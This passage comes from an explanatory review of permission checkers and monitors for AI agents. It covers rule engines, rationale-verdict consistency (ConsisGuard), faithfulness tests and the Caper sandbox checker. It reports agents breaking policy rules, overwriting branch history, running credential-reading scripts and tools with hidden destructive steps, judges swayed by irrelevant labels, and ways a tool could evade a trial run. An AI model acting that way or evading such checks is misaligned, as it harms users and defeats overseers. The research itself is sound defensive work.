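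The limit may also cover less than a reviewer would assume. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that these rules cover only the current session, and at most the last 24 hours. The calling software defines the session, and each new session restarts the count. An agent could therefore make more than five transfers in one afternoon and still pass a test for "no more than five transfers" if the transfers were spread over several sessions.

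Many tests reduce a score to a yes or no. Cedar rules in AgentCore can use the output of AI content filters, and AWS's sample rule forbids a request if the filter's confidence that it contains violence is above 0.7. Requests that score 0.02 and 0.69 both pass. In the same example, the administrator later lowers the threshold to 0.65, so a request that scored 0.68 and passed would now fail with the same content. AWS recommends choosing the threshold by running the rule on real traffic for days or weeks without enforcing it, and comparing the scores with examples that people have labelled. Printing the score and the threshold beside the word "pass" would help reviewers.

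A list of check results should have entries for "not run", "incomplete" and "not enforced" as well as for pass and fail, because reviewers otherwise tend to read a missing line as good news. AWS's engine, for example, can evaluate a trial rule without enforcing it, and has a separate signal for incomplete evaluations of such rules. One field in its traces records whether the engine evaluated any history-based rules for a request. AWS warns that this doesn't mean such a rule matched or determined the verdict, so showing the field as a green tick would misreport it.

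### How much of a policy can become exact rules

Exact rules are useful to a reviewer only if they cover a good part of the policy. Hong and colleagues investigated how many of the requirements in agent benchmarks could be enforced by symbolic guardrails, their term for checks in ordinary program code. Of the 80 agent safety and security benchmarks they started with, 61% gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only goals such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven stated requirements precisely enough to verify whether the agent had met them.

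The researchers analysed two of those seven, one about an airline's customer-service agent and one about a voice assistant in a car. They added a benchmark about medical records, for which AI models had generated most of the policy. Excluding sentences that weren't requirements on the agent left 126 requirements. The researchers judged that exact rules could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. The share was 82% for the airline, 94% for the car and 60% for the medical records. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. Five needed more elaborate methods, such as tracking the order of actions or the flow of information.

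They then ran agents on the three benchmarks with and without these checks. The agents received the full policy in their instructions either way.

| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
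| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records with a manipulative user, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

Violations were even more common when the medical agent had to build its own web requests instead of using eight purpose-built tools, at 39% on normal tasks and 78% with a manipulative user. With the checks in place, violations necessarily fell to zero in every setting, because the same code blocked and counted them. Task success rose in every comparison, even though people often expect guardrails to get in an agent's way, but the gains on the airline tasks were too small to rule out chance. After reading the agents' transcripts, Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped. A blocked agent learned which requirement it had broken and why, and could try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are old models now,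 and newer ones may break fewer rules without the checks.

Some checks also relied on information from the agent. Six of the 16 airline tools and six of the eight medical tools needed an extra input for the rule to check. To cancel a ticket, for example, the agent had to supply a customer ID, which the code compared with the ticket owner's ID. An agent that copied the owner's ID from the booking while talking to someone else would pass, unless another check confirmed that the ID belonged to the person it was talking to.

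The requirements that were hard to write as exact rules concerned tone, made-up information, following a procedure in order, and common sense. For example, one airline rule prohibited offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Hong and colleagues note that a developer could replace this with a precise rule that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A reviewer could trace every verdict under that rule, but it would also block compensation for a customer who wrote "I'd like my money back for the delay".

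The 74% probably doesn't carry over to coding agents. All the benchmarks with precise agent-wide rules covered agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools, and none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. In the billing case, "never grant a full administrator role" would be easy to write as an exact rule, but "do not grant a role broader than the task requires" would not, because what the task requires has to be inferred from the user's request.

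### Exact rules that rest on uncertain labels

Exact rules can cover more actions if a model first sorts the actions into categories and the rules apply to those categories. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a prototype that does this for people who don't write software. Users set "allow", "ask" or "never" for plain-language consequences such as spending money or deleting something. An agent's tools come with technical names and no such labels, so a language model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs and assigns the labels. The remaining steps follow exact rules. If several of the user's rules apply, the most restrictive one takes precedence. If there is no rule or the model's confidence is below 0.6, the user gets a permission prompt.

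To test the labelling, Yan had three people label 120 tools, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it. The model got the main type of action right for 90% of the test tools and the complete set of action labels right for 69%. When Yan ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools, the action labels for five of them varied between runs. Ten clear-cut tools got the same labels every time.

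Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of those they should have allowed. When low-confidence cases were sent to a person, 11% of the tools that should have been stopped could still run without review, and 7% of those that should have been allowed were stopped or triggered a needless prompt. This made the system more cautious but no better at telling the two groups apart (the signal detection measure $d'$ went from about 2.8 to 2.7). The model's confidence was of limited use because only three of the 120 tools fell below the threshold, and some of the inconsistently labelled ones stayed above it. Prompting also doesn't stop a tool by itself, because the user can approve it.

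Yan's experiment with participants used fixed labels that a researcher had checked, so these labeling errors didn't affect it. They would be hard to notice in a live system. If the model labels a deletion tool as an editing tool, the system won't apply the "never delete" rule, and a log of matched rules would correctly list whichever other rule decided the case. A reviewer would need to see the label next to the tool's description to notice the mistake.

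Even a correct label can be too coarse. The prototype labels each tool once, when the agent discovers it, and doesn't check what individual calls contain. A general database tool therefore gets the same label whether the agent uses it to look up one record or to delete the whole table. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own, even though the evaluation didn't include tools whose developers had written misleading descriptions.

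## Tests of whether the written rationale agrees with the verdict

Unlike a rule engine, a language model can generate a reason that contradicts its verdict. In the billing case, a checker could generate a rationale stating that the role gives full control of the account and then output "allow".

*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studies checkers that read a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, write a short rationale, and then label the text harmful or unharmful. It calls a mismatch between the rationale and the label the deliberation-to-enforcement gap. In under-enforcement, the checker describes a harm but labels the text unharmful. In over-enforcement, it gives reasons to think the text is harmless but blocks it anyway. A reviewer who sees both the rationale and the label can tell that they conflict, but not which one to believe.

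### Policy grounding and decision entailment

Wang, Chu and colleagues have a language model score each rationale on policy grounding and decision entailment. Policy grounding measures whether the rationale applies the policy correctly. A well-grounded rationale identifies the risk, refers to the right rule and connects that rule to the text, while a poorly grounded one is generic or cites an irrelevant rule. Decision entailment measures whether the verdict follows from the rationale. The model is instructed to give 10 points when the rationale fully supports the verdict and 1 to 3 when it supports the opposite verdict.

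A rationale can score well on either entailment or grounding and badly on the other. When Claude Code's checker treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history, its approval followed from its reasoning, so entailment would be high. But it misapplied the rule on consent, so grounding would be low.

The combined score is a weighted average:

$$S = \lambda \cdot \text{grounding} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{entailment}$$

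Here $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much grounding counts. The paper doesn't give the value used. Suppose a checker describes the billing role accurately and cites the right rule, but then contradicts them by allowing the action. If it scores 9 for grounding and 2 for entailment, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives it 5.5 overall. A vague rationale with no contradiction, scoring 5 for grounding and 6 for entailment, would also get 5.5. With a $\lambda$ of 0.8, the contradictory rationale would get 7.6 and the vague one 5.2.

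Multiplying the scores makes it harder for a high one to hide a low one. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) takes the geometric mean of three scores for the rationales of AI judges, which are models that compare two answers and pick the better one. The geometric mean of the two scores here would be 4.2 for the contradictory rationale and 5.5 for the vague one. That is an improvement, but a reader who sees 4.2 still can't tell that the checker allowed something it had just described as forbidden. Reporting entailment separately is simpler, and Wang, Chu and colleagues do so when they count mismatches. They use the average to choose training examples.

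### Training a checker for consistency

Most moderation datasets contain texts and correct labels but no rationales. Wang, Chu and colleagues used a large model, DeepSeek-R1, to write rationales from the policy, the text and the correct label. They discarded the low-scoring rationales and trained smaller models on the rest.

In a second stage of training, the researchers located the attention heads (components that carry information between words) that most affect the rationale and those that most affect the verdict. They then trained the model to keep the activity of both groups, and the difference between them, close to the pattern found in highly consistent examples.

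Wang, Chu and colleagues tested the ConsisGuard models on ten public datasets, five of requests and five of replies. The main measure was F1, a score out of 100 that combines the catch rate with the share of alarms that are correct. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 81.58 on requests and 81.65 on replies. GuardReasoner, an earlier checker that also reasons before its verdict, scored 80.82 and 81.22, so the improvement over existing checkers was under one point. They also report fewer mismatches of both kinds.

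Their comparisons with other training methods are more informative about what consistency measures.

| Version | F1, requests | Consistency, requests | F1, replies | Consistency, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 69.94 | 8.39 | 68.05 | 8.50 |
| 7B, trained with DPO | 80.69 | 9.65 | 80.88 | 9.71 |
| 7B, ConsisGuard | 81.58 | 9.36 | 81.65 | 9.42 |
| 3B, first stage of training removed | 74.09 | 8.53 | 76.28 | 8.72 |
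| 3B, second stage of training removed | 80.59 | 8.20 | 80.43 | 8.36 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the better one. It produced higher consistency than ConsisGuard but lower F1. The difference on requests may not mean much, since another table in the paper gives the same untrained model 8.02 instead of 8.39. Consistency and detection diverge much more in the two 3B rows, where the version that was 6.5 points worse at detecting harmful requests had the higher consistency score.

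Agreement between the rationale and the verdict does not make the verdict accurate. A checker that wrote "there is nothing harmful here" about every text and always answered "unharmful" would score very well on entailment but catch no harmful texts.

The scores also depend on the language model that assigns them, and Wang, Chu and colleagues say that more human validation would strengthen them. A fairly low entailment score doesn't necessarily mean a contradiction, because the scoring instructions also penalize other faults. For example, they deduct two points for each type of harm the rationale missed.

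People did read the rationales in a smaller study, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026). It tested a checker called Arbiter, which writes the best case for a request being safe, the best case for it being unsafe, a comparison that picks one, and then a verdict. Two annotators each read 200 examples. The comparison agreed with the verdict in about 85% of them and reached a different conclusion or none in the other 30 or so. The comparison was correct about 80% of the time. Arbiter's error rates on the full test set imply that its verdicts would be correct about 86% of the time on an even mix of safe and unsafe requests, so a mismatch is no reason to trust the comparison over the verdict.

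All of these tests concern text moderation, where the checker judges a request or a reply. Wang, Chu and colleagues leave agents to future work. An agent's action may be harder to judge, because the checker has to know what a role permits or what a script does. Some related evidence comes from *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026), which asked models whether to allow or block an action and also presented the same scenario as a choice between tool calls. A model could judge that an action should be blocked and still prefer to take it. This evidence is about agents' own choices, and a separate checker may behave differently.

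### Consistent rationales written after the decision

Even a checker with perfect scores could reach its verdict for one reason and write a suitable justification based on another. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which neither grounding nor entailment measures. Under this standard, an explanation is faithful only if it identifies every factor that causally mattered and correctly describes how those factors led to the decision.

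DeepSeek-R1 received the correct label before it wrote ConsisGuard's own training examples, so the examples justify a known answer. Islam and colleagues object to this practice in earlier checkers because it encourages reasoning that supports a predetermined decision.

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) tested whether the reasoning that safety checkers write affects their verdicts. Na trained the same small model on the same data with and without written reasoning, and the F1 scores were 81.35 with it and 81.42 without. When a reasoning checker wrote its reasoning from scratch several times for each text, the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of texts. Na also used a simple classifier to estimate, from the model's internal activity, how likely the text was to be harmful. The estimate was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict. Na concludes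 that the checker mostly settles on a verdict first and then justifies it.

The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because fresh reasoning about a clear case should reach the same verdict whether or not the verdict depends on it. Someone who adds up a column of numbers twice will usually get the same total, even though the total depends on the addition. The flat confidence is better evidence, but it shows only that an early leaning lasted, not that the reasoning was unable to change it.

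In a stronger test, *RFEval* (2026) replaces a model's reasoning with reasoning that supports a wrong answer and checks whether the model's answer follows it. If the answer depends on the reasoning, the model should get the question wrong. Across models and tasks, this kind of faithfulness had no reliable relationship with accuracy (correlation 0.09). So a developer can't infer from a checker's good catch rate that its rationales are faithful.

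Na's result may also depend on the task being easy. A model may need little reasoning to label a short text as harmful, and Na expects reasoning to help more where a policy has several steps or the checker must look things up. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. Deciding whether a cloud role exceeds a user's request seems closer to that kind of task. Claude Code's original two-stage checker reversed most of its first-stage false alarms after reasoning about them, but the reasoning may not account for all of that improvement, since the first stage was meant to be overcautious.

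### Changing the facts that a rationale cites

A developer can test a rationale more directly by changing a fact it cites and running the checker again. Suppose the checker blocks the billing role and gives the rationale that the role would allow changes to everything in the account. The developer could limit the role to viewing invoices but keep its name. If the checker still blocks it, something other than the broad permissions must be enough to cause the block. The developer could also keep the full permissions and remove the word "root" from the name. If the checker now allows the role, the block depended on the name and the rationale was misleading. Permission checkers are easy to test this way because the action never has to run.

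Islam and colleagues tested Arbiter, which lists the exact phrases that make a request unsafe. They took requests that Arbiter had correctly judged unsafe, deleted the listed phrases and ran it again. The average probability it gave to "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) likewise found that hiding the words a checker had highlighted made its classifications worse.

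So the phrases do affect the verdict, but Islam and colleagues don't describe a comparison with deleting other phrases of similar length. The listed phrases are also usually what makes the request harmful, so a competent checker should change its verdict when they are removed, however it produced the list. In the setting where the probability fell only to 0.56, Arbiter still slightly favoured "unsafe" on average with all of its stated evidence removed, which suggests the list was incomplete.

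An unchanged verdict doesn't always count against a rationale. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which applies such tests to models that answer questions about images, notes that an answer may still be valid after an edit to one cited detail. For example, a role that can delete databases and create users is still too broad if it loses one of those permissions. The edits themselves can also be wrong. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), a manual audit of 141 automatically edited examples found that 87.9% of the edits and their descriptions were correct.

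Another test is whether the rationale changes when the facts do. Sun and colleagues made small edits to one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then looked at what the AI judge wrote about that issue.

| AI judge | Rationale updated after the edit | Rationale repeated a claim the edit had made false |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 64.5% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 88.9% | 11.1% |
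| Qwen3-8B, before training | 87.2% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 93.4% | 7.3% |

The training rewarded rationales that were well supported, covered the important issues and led to the verdict. It clearly made the rationales more responsive to the evidence, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the rationales reflect how the model decides.

The same idea can produce explanations for reviewers. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes an AI system that sorts money-laundering alerts for human investigators and names the smallest change that would reverse its decision. For the billing action, such an explanation might be "this would be allowed if the role could only view invoices". The reviewer can see what to do next, and software can test the explanation by making the change and running the checker again. Adding such checks raised the system's score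 from 0.41 to 0.58 for naming changes that would actually reverse the decision. The gain is worthwhile, but an investigator would still need to test the named change before relying on it.

### Factors that a rationale leaves out

To find causes that the rationale never mentions, researchers add or change a detail in the input and check whether the verdict changes. Deleting the cited evidence can't identify these causes. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a simple version of this test that inserts a random adjective or adverb into the input. If the model's answer changes and its explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

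*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges with irrelevant labels. It showed six models pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of creative texts, labelling one of each pair as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the labels. On the factual questions, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards whichever answer had the recent date, and none of its rationales mentioned the date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between creative texts shifted by 71 points, and its rationales never mentioned the date either.

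On the factual questions, the rationales of two models mentioned the dates more often, 46% of the time for Gemma 3 and 57% for Qwen3. Their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On the creative texts, only 0% and 5% of their rationales mentioned the dates. All six models are old by now, and newer ones may do better.

Decision entailment would not detect this problem. If a judge picks an answer because of its recent date but praises it for being clear, the rationale still supports the verdict. A person reading the rationale would see nothing wrong either, because the answer may be clear.

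Models trained to reason at length before answering have the same weakness. Researchers in 2025 planted hints in questions and checked whether models that used a hint acknowledged it in their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites faithfulness rates from this research as low as 25% for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates cover only planted hints, and a checker's rationales about ordinary commands could be more or less faithful.

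Requiring a judge to record its evidence before scoring may make its verdicts less sensitive to labels. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models judge pairs of summaries of the same document. In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases by one model, so they differed little in substance. The judges first saw false labels for the kind of system that had written each summary, and then the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, they changed 76–85% of their verdicts when the labels changed. Under a second procedure, the judges first wrote notes with quotations from the texts. They could not edit these notes afterwards and had to base their scores on them alone. With this procedure, they changed only 5–22% of their verdicts.

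This may be partly because judges with locked notes declared more ties, which is the right answer for two paraphrases. But judges with a list of criteria and no locked notes also called most pairs ties when they saw no labels, yet they changed 76–82% of their verdicts when the labels changed. Locking the notes therefore seems to matter, although Tapwal and colleagues studied only summaries and reported no margins of error.

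A permission checker could follow the same order. For the billing action, it would first record what the user asked for and what the role permits, with the source of each, and only then compare them. The reviewer would get both lists along with the verdict.

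## Tests of judging a command by its text or by its effects

A checker that records its evidence before deciding can still miss a danger if that evidence doesn't include what the action does. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes the command `make clean && make`, which follows instructions stored in a project file called the Makefile. In one project, the "clean" instructions delete only the `build` folder, which the next step recreates, but in another they delete the source code and its history. A checker that reads only the request and the command has the same input in both projects. It could allow the command in both, with the sensible rationale that the user asked for a cleanup and this is the usual way to do one.

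Wu and colleagues built Caper, an automated checker that runs each command in isolation first and then judges what happened.

### How Caper checks a command

The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network access. When the agent proposes a command, Caper takes a snapshot of the container and runs the command there. A tracing tool records which files the command opens or changes, which programs it starts and which connections it attempts. Caper withholds the command's output from the agent and condenses the trace into a short effects report.

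A language model receives the report, the user's request, the conversation so far and the command. It returns a verdict of allow or block, a confidence score and a short reason. If the verdict is allow, Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent, so the command runs only once. If the verdict is block, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer alternative.

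The effects report covers lasting file changes, connection attempts and output. For small text files, it includes the lines that changed. It also lists any reads of files that usually hold secrets, without copying the secrets. Caper aims to keep the report to 4 KB and caps it at 8 KB. If Caper has to omit events, it includes a count of them.

In one recorded case, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which looks like a routine check of the outside packages a project uses. According to a 3.4 KB report on the 165 KB raw trace, the script read `.env`, a file where projects often keep passwords and keys, and printed 165 bytes of output. It also tried to reach three network addresses, 16 times each, but failed because the network was off. It made no lasting changes to files. The checker blocked the command with a confidence of 0.98, on the grounds that reading credentials and contacting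 outside addresses go beyond a dependency check.

These facts justify stopping the command, but they don't prove that the script was stealing anything. The connection attempts used port 53, which computers normally use to look up internet addresses. Caper links a file to later output or connections only because the same program read the file first. A harmless but carelessly written script might load its settings from `.env` and then look up a package server's address. Wu and colleagues say this script was trying to send the credentials out, but a reviewer with only the report would have to open the script to find that out.

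### Two benchmarks and the safe twins

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first, which puts agents into realistic software projects where an ordinary request can lead to harm. A project file may contain malicious instructions, the agent may pick a needlessly destructive method, or a note in the project may warn that the requested step is dangerous there. Wu and colleagues used 682 of the 716 tasks. They also corrected scoring rules that had counted some harmless commands as harmful, which lowered every system's measured rate of harm. Caper had the lowest rate under both the original and the corrected rules.

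The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, builds on tests of YoloFS, an experimental filesystem described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. YoloFS holds an agent's file changes in a staging area until the user commits or discards them, and gives the agent a summary of the changes after each command. In each of YoloFS-Ext's 102 tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The tool may be a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts, or a compiled program without source code.

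Each dangerous task has a safe version with the same request, command and project files, but without the harmful step in the tool's code. Blocking the safe version's command is therefore a false alarm, so a checker can't score well by blocking every unfamiliar tool.

The same AI agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, did the tasks with each of the six comparison systems, with Caper, and with no approval step.

| System | What it judges | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
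|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | – | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | Command text, mainly by fixed rules | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | Request, history and command | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Request and command | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | Request and command | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | User's messages and agent's tool calls | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
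| YoloFS | No checker; the agent sees its file changes | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | Conversation, command and effects | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

None of the five text-only checkers blocked the harmful commands more often than their safe twins. Auto mode, for example, blocked 3.9% of each and TS-Guard blocked 8.8% of each, so their sensitivity ($d'$) is zero. Caper blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the safe twins, for a $d'$ of about 3.3. A stricter text-only checker wouldn't have closed this gap, because it would have blocked more commands of both kinds.

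TS-Guard did worse on YoloFS-Ext than no approval. It blocked 39% of the commands that agents proposed there but rarely the harmful one, so it may have stopped agents from inspecting a tool before running it.

YoloFS-Ext suits Caper well. Caper's developers built it, and the hidden harm is always a file change, which the effects report shows directly. In SABER, more of the danger is visible in the command, and Caper's advantage is smaller. That advantage was largest for leaked information, where harm occurred in 4.3% of tasks with Caper and 18.5–26.1% with the six comparison systems. For the destruction of files or data, at least one of the other systems did slightly better than Caper.

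Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its score may differ from that of the product Anthropic ships. But Caper used the same OpenAI model, and when Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, harmful outcomes fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. For YoloFS, the researchers judged the staged files before any person had reviewed them, so a human reviewer might have rejected some of the harm counted in the 35.3%.

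The 1.0% false-alarm rate may not hold in ordinary work. On SABER, Caper blocked 23.7% of commands, or more than two per task. SABER has no safe twins, so it's unclear how many of these blocks were mistakes. With Caper, agents safely completed 48.6% of the SABER tasks, compared with 57.4% without any approval step, and they more often declined or stopped to ask the user.

### Predicted and observed effects

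Not every command would need a trial run if a model could work out the effects from the code. Wu and colleagues tested whether a model can do this by giving the same checker different evidence on YoloFS-Ext.

| Evidence given to the checker | Harmful outcomes | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
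| Observed effects without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |

A model made the predictions by reading the command and the files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep. The predictions reduced harm at least as well as observation did (the difference is four tasks out of 102), but the checker blocked three in five safe twins. It blocked every twin in which the tool was a compiled program, which the model couldn't read, and 46% of the twins in which the tool was a plain script, which the model could read. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the checker uncertain. The rationales in Codex and Claude Code are also based on predictions, since both products judge an action before it runs.

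The changed lines mattered for overwritten files. Ten overwriting tasks ended in harm when the report left these lines out, and three when it included them. A list of files makes a deletion obvious but may show an overwrite only as a change in file size. In one task, a deployment tool replaced the code in `src/app.js` with the comment `// removed`. Auto mode allowed the command, while Caper's checker detected the replacement and blocked it.

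Caper can't show changed lines for a database. In another task, a database update also dropped three tables, and the report showed that the file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The checker correctly identified possible data loss. But routine compacting can also shrink a database, so a list of the missing tables would have been much better evidence.

A checker needs good judgment to use evidence well. With a weaker model as the checker, showing it observed effects cut the share of safe twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9% but raised harmful outcomes from 25.5% to 33.3%. The model approved more commands, including some harmful ones. A person who skims an effects report could do the same.

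### Time and coverage

The trial run adds little time or expense. It added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The checker took about 3.2 seconds to reach a verdict, about the same as without a report. The median report on SABER was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw trace. The total cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019.

The gaps in coverage are more serious. Caper checks only shell commands, so it doesn't examine edits the agent makes with a file-editing tool. Restoring a snapshot also can't undo anything outside the container, which is why Caper turns off the network. In the billing case, the agent would grant the cloud role by sending a request to the cloud provider. A trial run would show only a failed connection, so the reviewer would still need the list of permissions. Commands that legitimately need the internet, such as installing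 a package, also fail unless an administrator lets approved addresses through. *Tether* (2026) describes a similar system that holds a network request and then forwards or drops it.

The report also describes only one run. A malicious tool could detect the trial environment and do no damage there, delay the harm until later, or spread it over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in these ways.

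Harm can be spread over several steps even without such an attacker, as in the invoice case. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to make other files. It detected 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 20% when the researchers removed its record of those steps.

### Tests with people

The Caper study's results show which information separates dangerous commands from safe ones. Because the judge was always an AI, they don't show whether people would read that information or use it well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, leaves for future research the hypothesis that previews of an action's effects lead to better decisions and not only to more confidence.

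YoloFS is designed for human review, but its developers' tests of agents didn't involve human reviewers either. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and accepted the changes in the other three. In one of those three, a deployment script deleted the source folder, and the agent saw this but took it for normal behaviour. YoloFS kept the deletion staged, so a user could still have rejected it, but might have made the same mistake as the agent.

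In another 112 routine tasks, a program stood in for the user and always chose "allow". YoloFS needed 0.4 responses per task, compared with 0.9 for ordinary Claude Code. This measures how often users are interrupted, not how well they judge requests. The wording of the requests is promising, though, because YoloFS asks about the file a program is trying to open, such as a private key, which most people could judge more easily than a build command.

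Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests in office tasks, half of which were malicious. Each volunteer used one of four screens. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43.3% with the exact details of the action, 32.5% with the user's original restriction and a full log of events, and 24.2% when the screen also described the combined consequence. Approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% with the first screen to 85.8% with the last.

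In signal detection terms, people became somewhat better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones ($d'$ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8) and much readier to reject requests in general ($c$ fell from about 0.75 to 0.19). Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. The last two screens contained the same facts, and stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. All the consequence statements were correct, and Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include wrong or incomplete ones to see whether reviewers notice.

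People may like seeing a command's effects whether or not it improves their judgement. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) gave seven programmers a tool that runs a script on a simulated copy of their files and shows what each line changes. One of the scripts, for deleting users' folders, was faulty. All seven gave the simulation the top rating for helpfulness, and several said it made them feel confident or comfortable. But the study had no comparison group and didn't measure how many mistakes people caught. In the prototype, a command that gave a file's full path would also reach the real file instead of the copy.

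Programmers already review the effects of agents' work when they read a file comparison before accepting a code change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes from coding agents on public projects over seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The agents may have improved during that time, which could justify both trends. Approval of changes written by people did not rise in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

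## Models of when checking is worth a reviewer's effort

Reviewers who approve more and comment less over time, as the people reviewing coding agents' changes did, may be getting careless, or they may have noticed that most of their checks find nothing. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is at least partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they expect to gain, and accept the answer unchecked if the effort is greater. Earlier work had mostly attributed overreliance to cognitive biases or misplaced trust.

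### What one check is worth

For a permission prompt, the account comes down to one inequality. Checking pays if

$$p \times s \times L > t,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the action is dangerous, $s$ is the chance that a check reveals the danger, $L$ is the loss if the action goes ahead, and $t$ is the time the check takes.

Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, the damage takes two hours to repair, and a check catches 80% of dangerous prompts. A check then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 7,200 seconds, or about 5.8 seconds per prompt, so a 5-second check saves time overall. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each of 1,000 prompts would spend 5.6 hours to save 1.6 hours.

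An explanation can make a check more worthwhile by making it faster or more accurate. Speed matters more in this example, because even a check that found every danger would be worth only 7.2 seconds of the reviewer's time. A perfect 20-second check would therefore not be worthwhile, but spending 5 seconds comparing two short permission lists would be. A fluent rationale that only makes approval feel safer changes none of the four quantities, but it may lower the reviewer's estimate of $p$ and so lead them to skip worthwhile checks.

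The table shows variations of the example. The losses are invented, but the 83% catch rate and 0.4% false-alarm rate in the last two rows come from Anthropic's tests of its two-stage checker.

| Situation | Value of a check, compared with approving unread | Does a 5-second check pay? | Does a 20-second check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5.8 seconds | Yes | No |
| Reviewer bears a quarter of the loss | 1.4 seconds | No | No |
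| Loss is 100 hours | 4.8 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated checker has approved the action | 1.0 second | No | No |
| Automated checker has flagged the action | 16.5 minutes | Yes | Yes |

About one in six flagged actions is dangerous, so each is worth minutes of a reviewer's attention. This is a good reason to let an automated checker filter the prompts first. But the dangerous actions the checker misses end up among the approved ones, which are hardly worth even a glance.

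The inequality also leaves out the time lost by wrongly rejecting harmless actions. If checking led to a mistaken rejection on 2% of prompts, and each mistake wasted a minute, it would add an average of 1.2 seconds per prompt, and the 5-second check would no longer be worth doing either.

### When somebody else bears the loss

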